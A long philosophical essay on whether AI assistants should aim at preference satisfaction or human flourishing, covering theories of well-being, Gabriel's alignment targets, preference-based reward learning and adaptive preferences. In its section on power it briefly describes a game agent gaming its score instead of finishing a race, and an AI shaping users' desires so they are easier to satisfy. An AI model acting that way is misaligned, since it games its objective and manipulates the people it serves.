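# Preference satisfaction or human flourishing: what a powerful AI should aim at when it helps people

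## What makes a life go well, and why would an AI need an answer?

Anyone who builds an AI to help people must decide what counts as helping. The usual answer is giving people what they ask for or prefer. There is an old objection to this answer, and a very capable AI makes it concrete. Suppose a nursing student has an AI assistant that can do nearly anything she asks. It writes her essays. Later it writes her job applications, plans her meals, words her messages to friends, tells her who was right after a quarrel, and talks her through each procedure on the ward over an earpiece. She asks for all of this and likes it. By forty she has had almost everything she wanted and her patients have done fine, but she understands little of her own work, has made nothing by her own effort, and knows her friends mostly through messages she did not write. The objection is that the assistant served her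 badly, even though it gave her only what she wanted.

Philosophers known as objective-list theorists and perfectionists would press this objection. They conclude that a powerful AI should also strengthen people, which means helping them develop their own abilities, judgement and character, as distinct from doing things for them. Other philosophers would answer that if she really has what she wants, and would still want it if she were fully informed, nobody can justifiably say her life is going badly. The underlying disagreement is about what well-being is.

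### Well-being and its neighbours

Well-being, or welfare, is what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Being good for someone is different from being good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Well-being also differs from morality, since somebody who gives money to a charity does a morally good thing but may or may not be better off for it. Wealth is not part of well-being because it is valuable only for what it brings, as the Happier Lives Institute's primer *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out.

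Happiness is harder to separate from well-being. In everyday speech, "happiness" often means a feeling of contentment, which may last an afternoon, while "well-being" can describe how a whole life goes. Some philosophers think that well-being consists in feeling good, but that theory has to be argued for. If we built it into the definition, we would decide the nursing student's case before examining it.

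Her case also shows why the phrase "in itself" is there. Everyone agrees that skill is useful to a nurse who must sometimes work without help. The objection depends on the stronger claim that understanding her work would be good for her even if the earpiece never failed.

### Four theories

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, where pleasure includes enjoying Shakespeare as well as enjoying a hamburger. The theory is appealing largely because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who doesn't enjoy it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, though none of it would really be happening. Hedonists have to accept that plugging in would make your life go better, or explain away the common reaction that it would not.

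According to the desire theory, or preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. (A preference is a desire that ranks one thing above another.) The world has to be as she wants it, whether or not she feels satisfied. If she wants to have climbed Everest, falsely believing that she did doesn't make her life go better. The theory owes much of its standing to welfare economists, who could observe people's choices far more easily than their pleasures. Some defenders count all desires, some give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, and some look to informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew and vividly grasped the relevant facts.

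Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Their lists differ. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

Perfectionism, a view that descends from Aristotle, gives a reason for having such a list. It holds that well-being consists in developing and exercising characteristically human capacities. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, then knowledge is good for people because it perfects that nature. This is unrelated to perfectionism in the everyday sense of demanding flawless work. Well-being as perfectionists and objective-list theorists understand it is often called flourishing. They would call the nurse's life thin because, although her desires are largely satisfied,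 it contains little knowledge, achievement, close relationship or exercise of ability.

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories, and this division has become standard. It has no separate category for perfectionism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as one possible account of why things belong on the objective list.

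A cruder division sorts theories into subjective and objective by whether they allow that something can be good for a person who has no favourable attitude to it at all. Desire theorists deny this, while objective-list theorists and perfectionists accept it. Hedonism is objective in this sense, even though pleasure is in the mind, and Fletcher regards it as a list with one item. His example of an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear that it will corrupt his soul shows why. If some pleasure reaches the ascetic anyway, a hedonist must count it as good for him, even though he does not want it.

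Following Roger Crisp, Fletcher also distinguishes theories that list goods from theories that explain what makes them good. Similarly, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while divine-command theory explains what makes any act wrong (God forbids it) without listing any. Desire theory is explanatory. It gives the condition under which something is good for you, and you find out which things meet that condition by finding out what you desire. An objective-list theory names the goods and may offer no further explanation, on the ground that none exists. Aristotle's theory both lists the goods and explains what makes them good.

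An engineer who builds desire theory into a machine can have it find out what a person wants, without needing a prior view about friendship or knowledge. An engineer who uses Fletcher's list knows what to look for, but Fletcher leaves open how much each item counts against the others. Neither theory permits the engineer to impose anything on people because, as Fletcher notes, the fact that something would be good for you does not entitle others to foist it on you.

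### What an AI could serve

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's makers think it ought to serve, such as instructions, preferences or interests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical question of how to build a target into a machine from the normative question of which target to choose. Gabriel doubts that developers can solve the technical question first and add the values later, because the method of building a system may limit which values it can be given. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This suits the goal of maximizing something much better than it suits respect for rights, or the idea that a certain amount is enough.

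He distinguished six targets. Suppose the nursing student, the night before a deadline, types: "Write my essay on heart failure. It has to pass."

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her words | Write an essay that scrapes a pass, since she asked for no more |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her words | Write a good essay of the right length, in something like her own style |
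| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | Hand over the text without explanations, because she has always scrolled past them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Point out that next month's exam covers heart failure, and teach her the material if she cares about that exam |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Help her to write the essay herself, because understanding is good for her |
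| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the lights of an individual or a society | Weigh the university's rules and her future patients too, and perhaps refuse to write work that she will pass off as her own |

Gabriel finds problems with each. Following instructions literally can produce results a person doesn't want, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful, even when an AI understands them perfectly. Behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, because many different sets of wants fit the same conduct. The student may skip explanations because they bore her, because she already knows the material, or because it is two in the morning and she is tired. Behaviour also reflects people's mistakes, addictions and adaptive preferences, which form when a person adjusts to poor options and stops wanting what she cannot have.

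Informed preferences avoid some of these errors but do not guarantee a worthwhile aim. Gabriel, echoing David Hume, notes that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. A student who wants only the certificate may still want the essay when she is fully informed. A further difficulty arises if she would want tuition if she were informed but does not want it now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a desire theorist can count only desires that a person actually has. Someone who thinks the tuition benefits her anyway has become an objective-list theorist who uses hypothetical desires as evidence of what belongs on the list.

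Gabriel thinks that interests are a better aim, since people disagree less about the core of well-being (such as health, education, autonomy and social relationships) than about which ends are rational. But even if stealing is in my interest, that does not make it right for an AI to steal for me. He ends up favouring values, in the form of fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

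By describing interests in this list as what is best for a person "objectively speaking", Gabriel has already taken a side in the philosophers' dispute about well-being. A desire theorist would deny that the student has any interests beyond her suitably informed desires, and so would merge two rows of the table into one. Choosing between those two rows means taking a side in the same dispute, and no engineering result will settle it.

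AI researchers have often not noticed that they had a choice about what to aim at. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) remarks that the literature frequently confuses Gabriel's targets with one another, and a review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found researchers still using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In practice, researchers have tended to default to preferences. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts rely heavily on what users' choices or clicks suggest they want. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes most AI systems deployed at scale as built on the assumption that by following people's preferences, a system will also follow their values.

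### What reward learning measures

One training method uses people's preferences directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write down a rule for it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would pick. The robot's controller then learned to do whatever the reward model scored highly, while the researchers kept correcting the model with new comparisons.

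With language models, raters compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns a pair of scores into a prediction:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of r(a) minus r(b). The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 88 per cent if answer a scores two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

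Predictions of which answer a rater will choose depend only on the gap between the answers' scores. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no meaningful zero above which an answer leaves the user better off than no answer would. Scores learned from comparisons can only rank answers by how likely a rater is to choose them.

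Raters can also judge only what they see. A clip of a backflip shows everything that makes it good. But a rater who compares a finished essay on heart failure with a tutor's patient questions about it sees only the two texts, not the student's exam next month or work on the ward ten years later, and may well prefer the essay. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which applied the method to a version of GPT-3, reports that the model learned the preferences of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time and could not see the context in which anyone would use an answer. The paper adds that the companies who supplied the requests may not be pursuing their own users' well-being, for example when a customer wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

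This doesn't make reward learning a desire theory. Raters could be told to choose whichever answer would leave the user more capable, and the same formula would work. But the result would still record a rater's judgement of an answer, not how the user's life went. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes the method as one of several components of training and says it largely shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer component rewards a model for solving problems whose solutions can be checked. That measures whether a task got done, which was never in doubt in the nursing student's case.

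### Why power raises the stakes

With a weak assistant the choice of target hardly matters. If the essay is bad, the student has to find the mistakes and mend them, and she learns about heart failure on the way. Most people have had to develop some ability in order to get much of what they want (inherited money has always loosened the connection for a few), and I suspect

 that this is one reason why the theories so seldom disagree about ordinary lives. The Happier Lives Institute observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible account. A powerful AI breaks the connection. It can supply the essay, the career and the well-worded apology to somebody who has developed none of the abilities that used to produce them, and then a desire theorist and a perfectionist looking at the same life will give different verdicts on it.

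Small errors in the target also matter more under strong optimisation. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He warns that a proxy for our real objective can be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum. If preference satisfaction is such a proxy for a good life, a mediocre assistant that pursues it will mostly do good, but a superb one may not.

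A powerful AI can also shape what people want. A system rewarded for satisfying its users can do so by leading them to want things it can easily provide. Even a system with no such incentive will change people by helping them. After ten years of using the earpiece, the nurse may no longer want to understand her work, and her contentment will then look like evidence that the assistant chose well. A desire theorist has to say whether to judge her life by the desires she had as a student or the ones she has at forty. Perfectionists have a standard that stays the same when her desires change, but they have to explain why it should govern her life if she doesn't share it.

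## Why think that a life goes well when preferences are satisfied?

A perfectionist who calls the nurse's life thin has to explain why his standard applies to her, but a desire theorist doesn't, because he judges her life by what she wants. This accounts for much of desire theory's appeal and many of its difficulties.

### The simple theory

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, states the simplest version. It is good in itself for a person to get what she wants, and bad in itself for her to want something that does not happen. The stronger the desire, the more it counts either way. If someone has n desires with strengths s₁ to sₙ, then

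well-being = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

where f is +1 if the thing she wants happens and −1 if it doesn't. The minus sign is less settled than the plus sign. Heathwood (2022) devoted a later paper, *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, to the question of what the bad counterpart of desire satisfaction is. Desire theorists also disagree about whether a desire should count for more if the person has held it for longer.

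Fulfilment does not depend on what the person feels or knows, so the theory implies that someone's life can be improved by events they never learn about. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life better. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires about oneself, but then a devoted fan gains nothing when her team wins. Heathwood has suggested counting only fulfilment that the person is aware of, which implies that an affair does not harm the betrayed spouse if it is never discovered.

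The "strength" of a desire is ambiguous too. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought to quit and seeks medical help, but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke is stronger in the sense that it wins when he feels the urge, and perhaps also in the sense that he feels it more intensely. But he would rather satisfy his desire to quit, which makes that desire stronger in a third sense. Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, thought that only this last sense is a guide to Jack's welfare, so he based his theory on preferences rather than on desires as such.

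Economists turn preference rankings into numbers by looking at gambles. If a man would give up a guaranteed holiday for a one-in-four chance of a university place, but not for any smaller chance, then the place matters four times as much to him as the holiday (if getting neither counts as zero). Harsanyi defends this method in a paper reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He argues that if someone has risked his life escaping a despotic government in order to study, we can be reasonably sure that education is very important to him.

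The formula adds up every desire in a life. A desire theorist can instead ask which whole life the person most wants to lead, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose the nursing student strongly wants to understand her work (strength 20) and also has a hundred small desires of strength 1, for things such as finished essays and planned meals. With the earpiece, she satisfies all the small desires but doesn't gain the understanding, for a total of 100 − 20 = 80. Without it, she gains the understanding and satisfies sixty of the small desires, for a total of 20 + 60 − 40 = 40. The life with the earpiece has the higher total, but if someone described both lives to her, she might well choose the one without it.

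Parfit favoured the whole-life version because, on the summing version, someone could improve your life by addicting you to a drug and then supplying it every morning. But some people never think about their lives as a whole, and their lives can still go well or badly. It is also not obvious that a wish about one's whole life should always outweigh the wishes of the moment, since someone can form a grand plan at eighteen and be wrong about it.

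### The case for the theory

Heathwood doubts that anyone will find many direct arguments about something as basic as what is good for people. The best-known one starts from Peter Railton's resonance requirement, the principle that nothing is good in itself for a person unless he would find it at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware. Heathwood (2014) imagines somebody who doesn't like, want or care about freedom, and asks how freedom in itself could benefit him.

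Many people find the resonance requirement obvious, but desire theory goes well beyond it. Sen and Williams, writing about moral importance, distinguish between treating desire as an "admission condition" and treating it as the measure of a thing's importance. The same distinction applies to welfare. A hybrid theorist, who thinks that well-being requires something worthwhile that the person also wants or enjoys, can fully accept the resonance requirement. On her view, friendship counts only for people who want it, but its value depends on how good the friendship is. As Sen and Williams point out, this kind of view has the awkward implication that a thing of great value becomes worthless the moment a very faint desire for it disappears. Desire theory avoids this jump because it holds that the value shrinks along with the desire.

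Railton's condition that a person be rational and aware also leaves the nurse's life open to criticism. At forty she has no interest in understanding her work, but she might want to understand it if she knew what that was like.

Harsanyi turned a similar thought into what he called the principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepted that people can be wrong about their interests. A man with pneumonia may ask for one drug because he thinks it is the best, when only another would work. But Harsanyi thought that saying the man wants something bad for him makes sense only if it means that his request conflicts with his own deeper preferences, in this case to get well. The philosopher G. E. Moore had measured welfare by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved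 in philosophy or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people do not live only for such states, and that he could not see how anybody would prove that they should.

Preference autonomy nearly restates desire theory, so it will not persuade someone who already rejects that theory. But it does show that such a person must defend the claim that somebody can be wrong about her own good even when nothing she cares about, on the surface or deep down, counts against her choice.

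Desire theorists also need few metaphysical assumptions. What a person wants is a psychological fact. A naturalist, who thinks that values must belong to the world that science studies, can hold that for something to be good for a person is simply for that person to want it. Moore had to claim that worthwhile mental states have special "nonnatural qualities", for which Harsanyi saw no evidence. Harsanyi's objection is stronger against Moore than against perfectionists, who appeal to facts about human capacities. But perfectionists still have to explain why exercising a capacity is good for the person who has it.

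Another argument is based on reasons for action. If a person has reason to do only what satisfies her desires, and she always has some reason to do what is in her interest, then her interest must lie in satisfying her desires. Few people would deny the second premise, but the first is about as controversial as desire theory itself.

Nozick's experience machine gives desire theorists an advantage over hedonists. Someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it. On the machine she would only seem to, so her desire would be frustrated, and on their view her life would go worse for it. Desire theorists can therefore explain why plugging in would be a loss without putting achievement or truth on a list of goods. Harsanyi extends the point to money, success, love and respect, which people want to have and not merely to believe they have. He also recalls that Freud refused strong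 painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. A desire theorist can easily agree that this choice was good for Freud, which is hard for a hedonist to accept.

This advantage depends on what people want. If a man wants only pleasant experiences and doesn't care whether they are real, a desire theorist has to tell him to plug in. Anyone who thinks the machine would be bad even for him needs a different theory.

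Desire theorists can also try to explain the evidence for objective lists in their own terms. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, so these would look like objective goods even if their value depended entirely on people's wanting them. Harsanyi lists many things that human beings commonly desire, including health, love, worthwhile accomplishment, understanding the world and developing one's abilities. He argues that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who had no desire for company and could not enjoy it. We can test this explanation by imagining a human being who lacks one of the common desires. If someone had no desire for friendship, Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit him as that it would.

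Objectivists think that this gets the explanation backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Aristotle, people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, not the other way round. When the philosopher T. M. Scanlon raised a version of this objection, Harsanyi agreed that people want friends because they expect friends to be good for them. But he said they have learned this from experience, because friends give them company, support and fun, and so satisfy needs and desires they already have.

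The answer is good, except that Harsanyi repeatedly mentions needs alongside desires and traces both to a common human nature. If human needs explain why friendship is good for people, then a person who needs friends but does not want them is missing something, which is what an objectivist would say.

### Preferences as evidence

One can take preferences seriously without accepting any of these arguments. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and used people's desires, expressed in money, only to measure it. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, wants to use preferences as a measure again, but without committing to any view of what welfare is.

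Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot be preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can make even a selfish person prefer what is worse for him. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), Hausman denies that welfare is the satisfaction even of informed and rational preferences. But in *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he argues that satisfied preferences can be evidence of well-being, whatever well-being is, just as a thermometer reading can be good evidence of a fever without being the fever.

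According to Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hausman treats a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser only if she has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is trying to benefit herself. Hersch's example is a woman with a drink containing arsenic. She might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is, or because she is too distressed to judge well. She might also drink it knowingly, because nothing else will convince the authorities that a water source for millions of people is full of arsenic. Her choice doesn't show that the drink is good for her in any of these cases.

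Hausman relies on platitudes to tell whether the conditions hold without first settling what well-being is. Examples are that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well, including life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. Hausman gives no reason to go by people's choices when these measures disagree with them. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) adds a related doubt, since it has not been shown that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available.

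It matters a great deal for an AI whether satisfying someone's preferences is what makes her life go well, or whether her preferences are only evidence of what would. On either view, an assistant that has just met the student has good reason to go by her preferences. But if they are evidence, an assistant with ten years of records and a good idea of how other nurses' lives have turned out may come to have better evidence, and could conclude that she is badly off even with what she wants. On the desire theory, the assistant could learn from other data that she was misinformed or wanted something else more, but not that a life which fulfilled all her informed desires was bad for her, because fulfilling them is what makes a life good for her.

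### Informed desires and ideal advisors

Desire theorists have tried to deal with false beliefs and unselfish preferences by being more careful about which desires they count. The easiest restriction concerns means. A woman wants snow in the mountains, but only so that she can ski on her trip. It snows after she has had to cancel, and the snow does her no good. So most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. (There are awkward cases even here. A father's wish to see straight A's on his son's report card may be only a wish for a means to something else, yet the report card does seem to be good for him.)

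Counting only what a person wants for its own sake does not exclude every desire that depends on a false belief. Heathwood imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his desire still counts. The standard remedy is idealisation, which replaces his actual desires with the ones he would have if he were informed. The information has to be non-evaluative, because including facts about what is good for him would assume what the theory is meant to explain.

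The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined a theory of this kind but did not accept it. He imagined a person who could foresee perfectly, both emotionally and intellectually, what it would be like to have each thing she might desire. John Rawls later identified a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after reflecting carefully on the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out the plan. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

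People who judge well-being by preferences about whole lives need idealisation as much as people who add up individual desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. His preference to stay may be a mistake even though it is about his life as a whole.

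James Griffin, who wrote on well-being in the 1980s, raised a problem for theories that count informed desires. If Griffin fully appreciated caviar, he would want some. But he doesn't care for it, so giving him caviar now would do him no good unless it was meant to train his palate. An informed-desire theorist seems committed to saying that it would benefit him, because his better-informed self would want it. Heathwood suspects that such a theorist has abandoned the intuition that made desire theory attractive, which is that a thing cannot benefit someone who is indifferent to it.

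A student who would love cardiology if she understood it may find it tedious now, so an assistant that insists on teaching her may, as with the caviar, be giving her something she can get nothing out of. Griffin's exception applies too, since the lessons may be worth having if they will bring her to enjoy the subject. But a desire theorist then has to decide how much weight to give to desires that the lessons themselves produce.

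Railton's remedy was to turn the informed self into an advisor. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* states the view that something is good for a person if she, made fully rational and fully informed, would want her actual self to desire it. Griffin's advisor knows that the actual Griffin cannot yet enjoy caviar, and would presumably recommend something else. An AI following this theory would have to work out what a better-informed version of the student would want for the actual student, given her tastes, patience and free time, and not just what the student would want if she knew everything.

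The advisor might not be kind. Heathwood imagines one who looks at his actual self and thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me." To rule this out, a theorist could stipulate that the advisor's only aim is the well-being of the person he advises, a formulation Heathwood takes from the philosopher Richard Arneson. But this makes the account circular, because it defines what is good for a person as whatever someone who wanted what is good for her would want her to have. A programmer who told a machine to act as the student's benevolent advisor would have the same problem, because he would not yet have told it what is good for her.

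### Keeping the desires people actually have

Heathwood answers the cherry pie case without changing the simple theory. He separates what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. Suppose his desire for pie has strength 5, and eating it will frustrate his desires not to feel sick (strength 8) and to go hiking the next day (strength 4). If he eats the pie, the total is 5 − 8 − 4 = −7. If he leaves it, the total is −5 + 8 + 4 = 7. Getting the pie is therefore good in itself, as the theory implies, but eating it is bad all things considered.

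An informed-desire theorist has to hope that full information would end a man's craving for a pie he is allergic to. Heathwood can allow that the man might still crave it after learning of the allergy. The caviar case isn't a problem for Heathwood either, because Griffin doesn't want caviar, so giving it to him fulfils no desire.

Summing also helps with unselfish preferences. Overvold argued that desire theorists make self-sacrifice impossible. A person who acts voluntarily and with full information does what she most wants to do, and if getting what she most wants is always best for her, she can never sacrifice anything. The summing version allows self-sacrifice. A woman may most want her sister to have her kidney and be worse off when she gives it, because her own desires are less satisfied over the years than if she had kept it.

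In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood proposes a different kind of restriction, on which a desire counts only if the person is genuinely attracted to what she wants, not merely disposed to try to get it. On this view, someone who keeps a promise only grudgingly gains nothing from having kept it, though she may gain a good deal if she is genuinely attracted to keeping it. The restriction would also exclude the morning craving of Parfit's addict, who finds nothing appealing in the drug. It would exclude much of what a computer can learn from clicks as well, since clicks are evidence of what people are disposed to do, not of whether it attracts them.

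### What is left to attack

Philosophers have found a paradox in the theory. A man might loathe himself so much that his only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, he has everything he wants, so according to the theory he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so he is. The paradox is real, but it depends on a man having a single, very peculiar desire, and it doesn't address the worry about the nurse.

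Heathwood's correction doesn't settle the worry about the nurse, because it relies on bad choices leading to frustration. Eating the pie is a mistake because of the frustrations that follow. In most lives bad choices do lead to frustration sooner or later, so a desire theorist can count them as bad by weighing the satisfactions against the frustrations. But a sufficiently capable assistant prevents the frustrations. It has an antidote ready for the allergy, and it helps the nurse through her earpiece on every shift, so she never suffers any frustration from the essay she did not write.

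More information may not change the verdict either. The nurse may learn exactly what it would be like to understand her work, picture it vividly, and still prefer the earpiece, to which she is genuinely attracted. On every version of desire theory described here, her life can then be a very good one. To deny this, the critic has to find fault with the desires themselves. He might argue that what she wants is not worth much, that she has merely adapted to what was on offer, or that her assistant changed what she wanted.

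## Can people get everything they want and still live thin lives?

We can turn the complaint about the nurse into a general argument against desire theory:

1. If desire theory is true, then anyone who gets nearly everything she wants has a life that goes well for her.
2. Some people could get nearly everything they want and still, like the nurse, have thin lives.
3. A thin life does not go well for the person who lives it.
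4. So desire theory is false.

The argument is valid, so a desire theorist has to reject a premise. He can deny premise 2 by arguing that people with thin lives lack something they want, however contented they seem, or he can deny premise 3 and say that a thin life is good for someone who wants nothing else. How plausible either reply is depends on why the person wants so little. She may simply want trivial things, or she may never have come across the things that would have enriched her life. Hardship may have taught her not to want much, or somebody may have trained her to want only what is easy to provide. Critics of desire theory often fail to distinguish these cases, but a reply that works for one may fail for another.

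### Trivial desires

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines a man of great intellect whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the grass counter is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her other options and still chooses to count grass. Nobody has deprived her of anything or misled her. If her life still goes badly for her, then a good life depends on what people want as well as on whether they get it.

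The mathematician's case is harder for desire theorists than another example in the same entry, in which a soul waiting to be born can choose eighty years as a human being or a life of any length as a barely sentient oyster. Critics use the oyster against hedonists, because a long enough oyster life must eventually contain more pleasure than the human one. Desire theorists who add up fulfilled desires have the same problem, because enough tiny desires would eventually outweigh those of a human life. They can avoid it by asking which whole life a person most wants, since few people would choose the oyster's. That reply doesn't help with the mathematician, because the whole life she most wants is one spent counting grass.

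An informed-desire theorist may hope that the mathematician would stop wanting to count blades of grass if she vividly grasped what else she could do. Heathwood finds it hard to see why full information must always have this effect. He mentions a suspicion that people who expect this effect are unconsciously assuming that idealisation removes desires for things it isn't good to get. The suspicion seems fair. We could tell the mathematician what it is like to prove a theorem, how much her colleagues would admire her, and how she will probably feel at sixty, and she might listen carefully and still go back to counting. We want to tell her that grass is not worth counting, but that is a value judgement, and the theory allows her only non-evaluative facts.

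So the better reply is to accept, as Rawls did, that the mathematician's life goes well. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that made the man in his example avoid people. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and nobody can change this, Rawls thought a rational plan for him would centre on counting grass. Heathwood points out that we can still criticise such desires on moral or aesthetic grounds. The mathematician may be wasting a talent that would have benefited other people, or her life may be a little ridiculous, but neither makes her badly off.

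We can test this reply with a suggestion from Stephen Darwall, which the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions. Darwall holds that what is good for a person is what one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. The mathematician's mother might be sorry about the lost theorems for the sake of mathematics, so suppose somebody else proves them all. Many parents would still be sorry for their daughter. A desire theorist can reply that the mother suspects her daughter is lonely or will come to regret her choice, and that stipulating otherwise doesn't change how we feel. That may be right, but it is hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the case philosophical "bedrock", and people who disagree about it seem to have little left to appeal to.

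In *Utilitarianism*, Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill trusted "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure, to prefer the higher kind. This is an early form of the appeal to informed preferences. Its weakness is that the judges choose as the people they have become. A fool's life would frustrate Socrates because he has abilities he couldn't use in it. It doesn't follow that the fool, who lacks those abilities, would be better off with Socrates' dissatisfactions. Unlike the grass-counter, who knows what she is giving up, the fool has never tried philosophy and might want it if he did.

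### Desires shaped by deprivation

Aesop's fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences. On his account, a preference is adaptive if a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, through a process she neither chooses nor notices. He distinguishes this from learning, which people seldom reverse. Someone who prefers the city when she lives in the city, and the country when she lives in the country, has probably just adapted to each. Elster was thinking mainly of politics. Under feudalism people did not aspire to equality, and the industrial revolution brought out a discontent that eventually did them good.

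Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that Elster condemns too many adaptive preferences. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People give up such ambitions because they can't achieve them, and are probably better off for it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally. He argues that many are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we should use the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* counters that some are irrational at first sight, because people change the meaning of the reasons for the new preference. The fox, for example, might still believe that sour grapes are not worth having but change what he counts as sour.

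Bruckner's test suits a desire theorist because it leaves the judgement to the person whose life it is. But a woman who has never expected much may look at her modest wants and approve of them for the same reason she has them. This worries Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, whose examples concern food, health and safety.

Sen cites a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were particularly deprived in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation complain less, and that utilitarians who judge welfare by satisfaction will endorse this distortion. The survey is strong evidence against measuring welfare by complaints, but weaker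 evidence against desire theory, because nobody asked the widows whether they would like to be healthier.

Nussbaum's own cases come closer to people who have everything they want and still live thin lives. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln, earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum mainly argues against using people's existing preferences to choose constitutional principles, and a desire theorist could agree with her. But if these women had all they wanted, a desire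 theorist seems committed to saying that their lives were going well.

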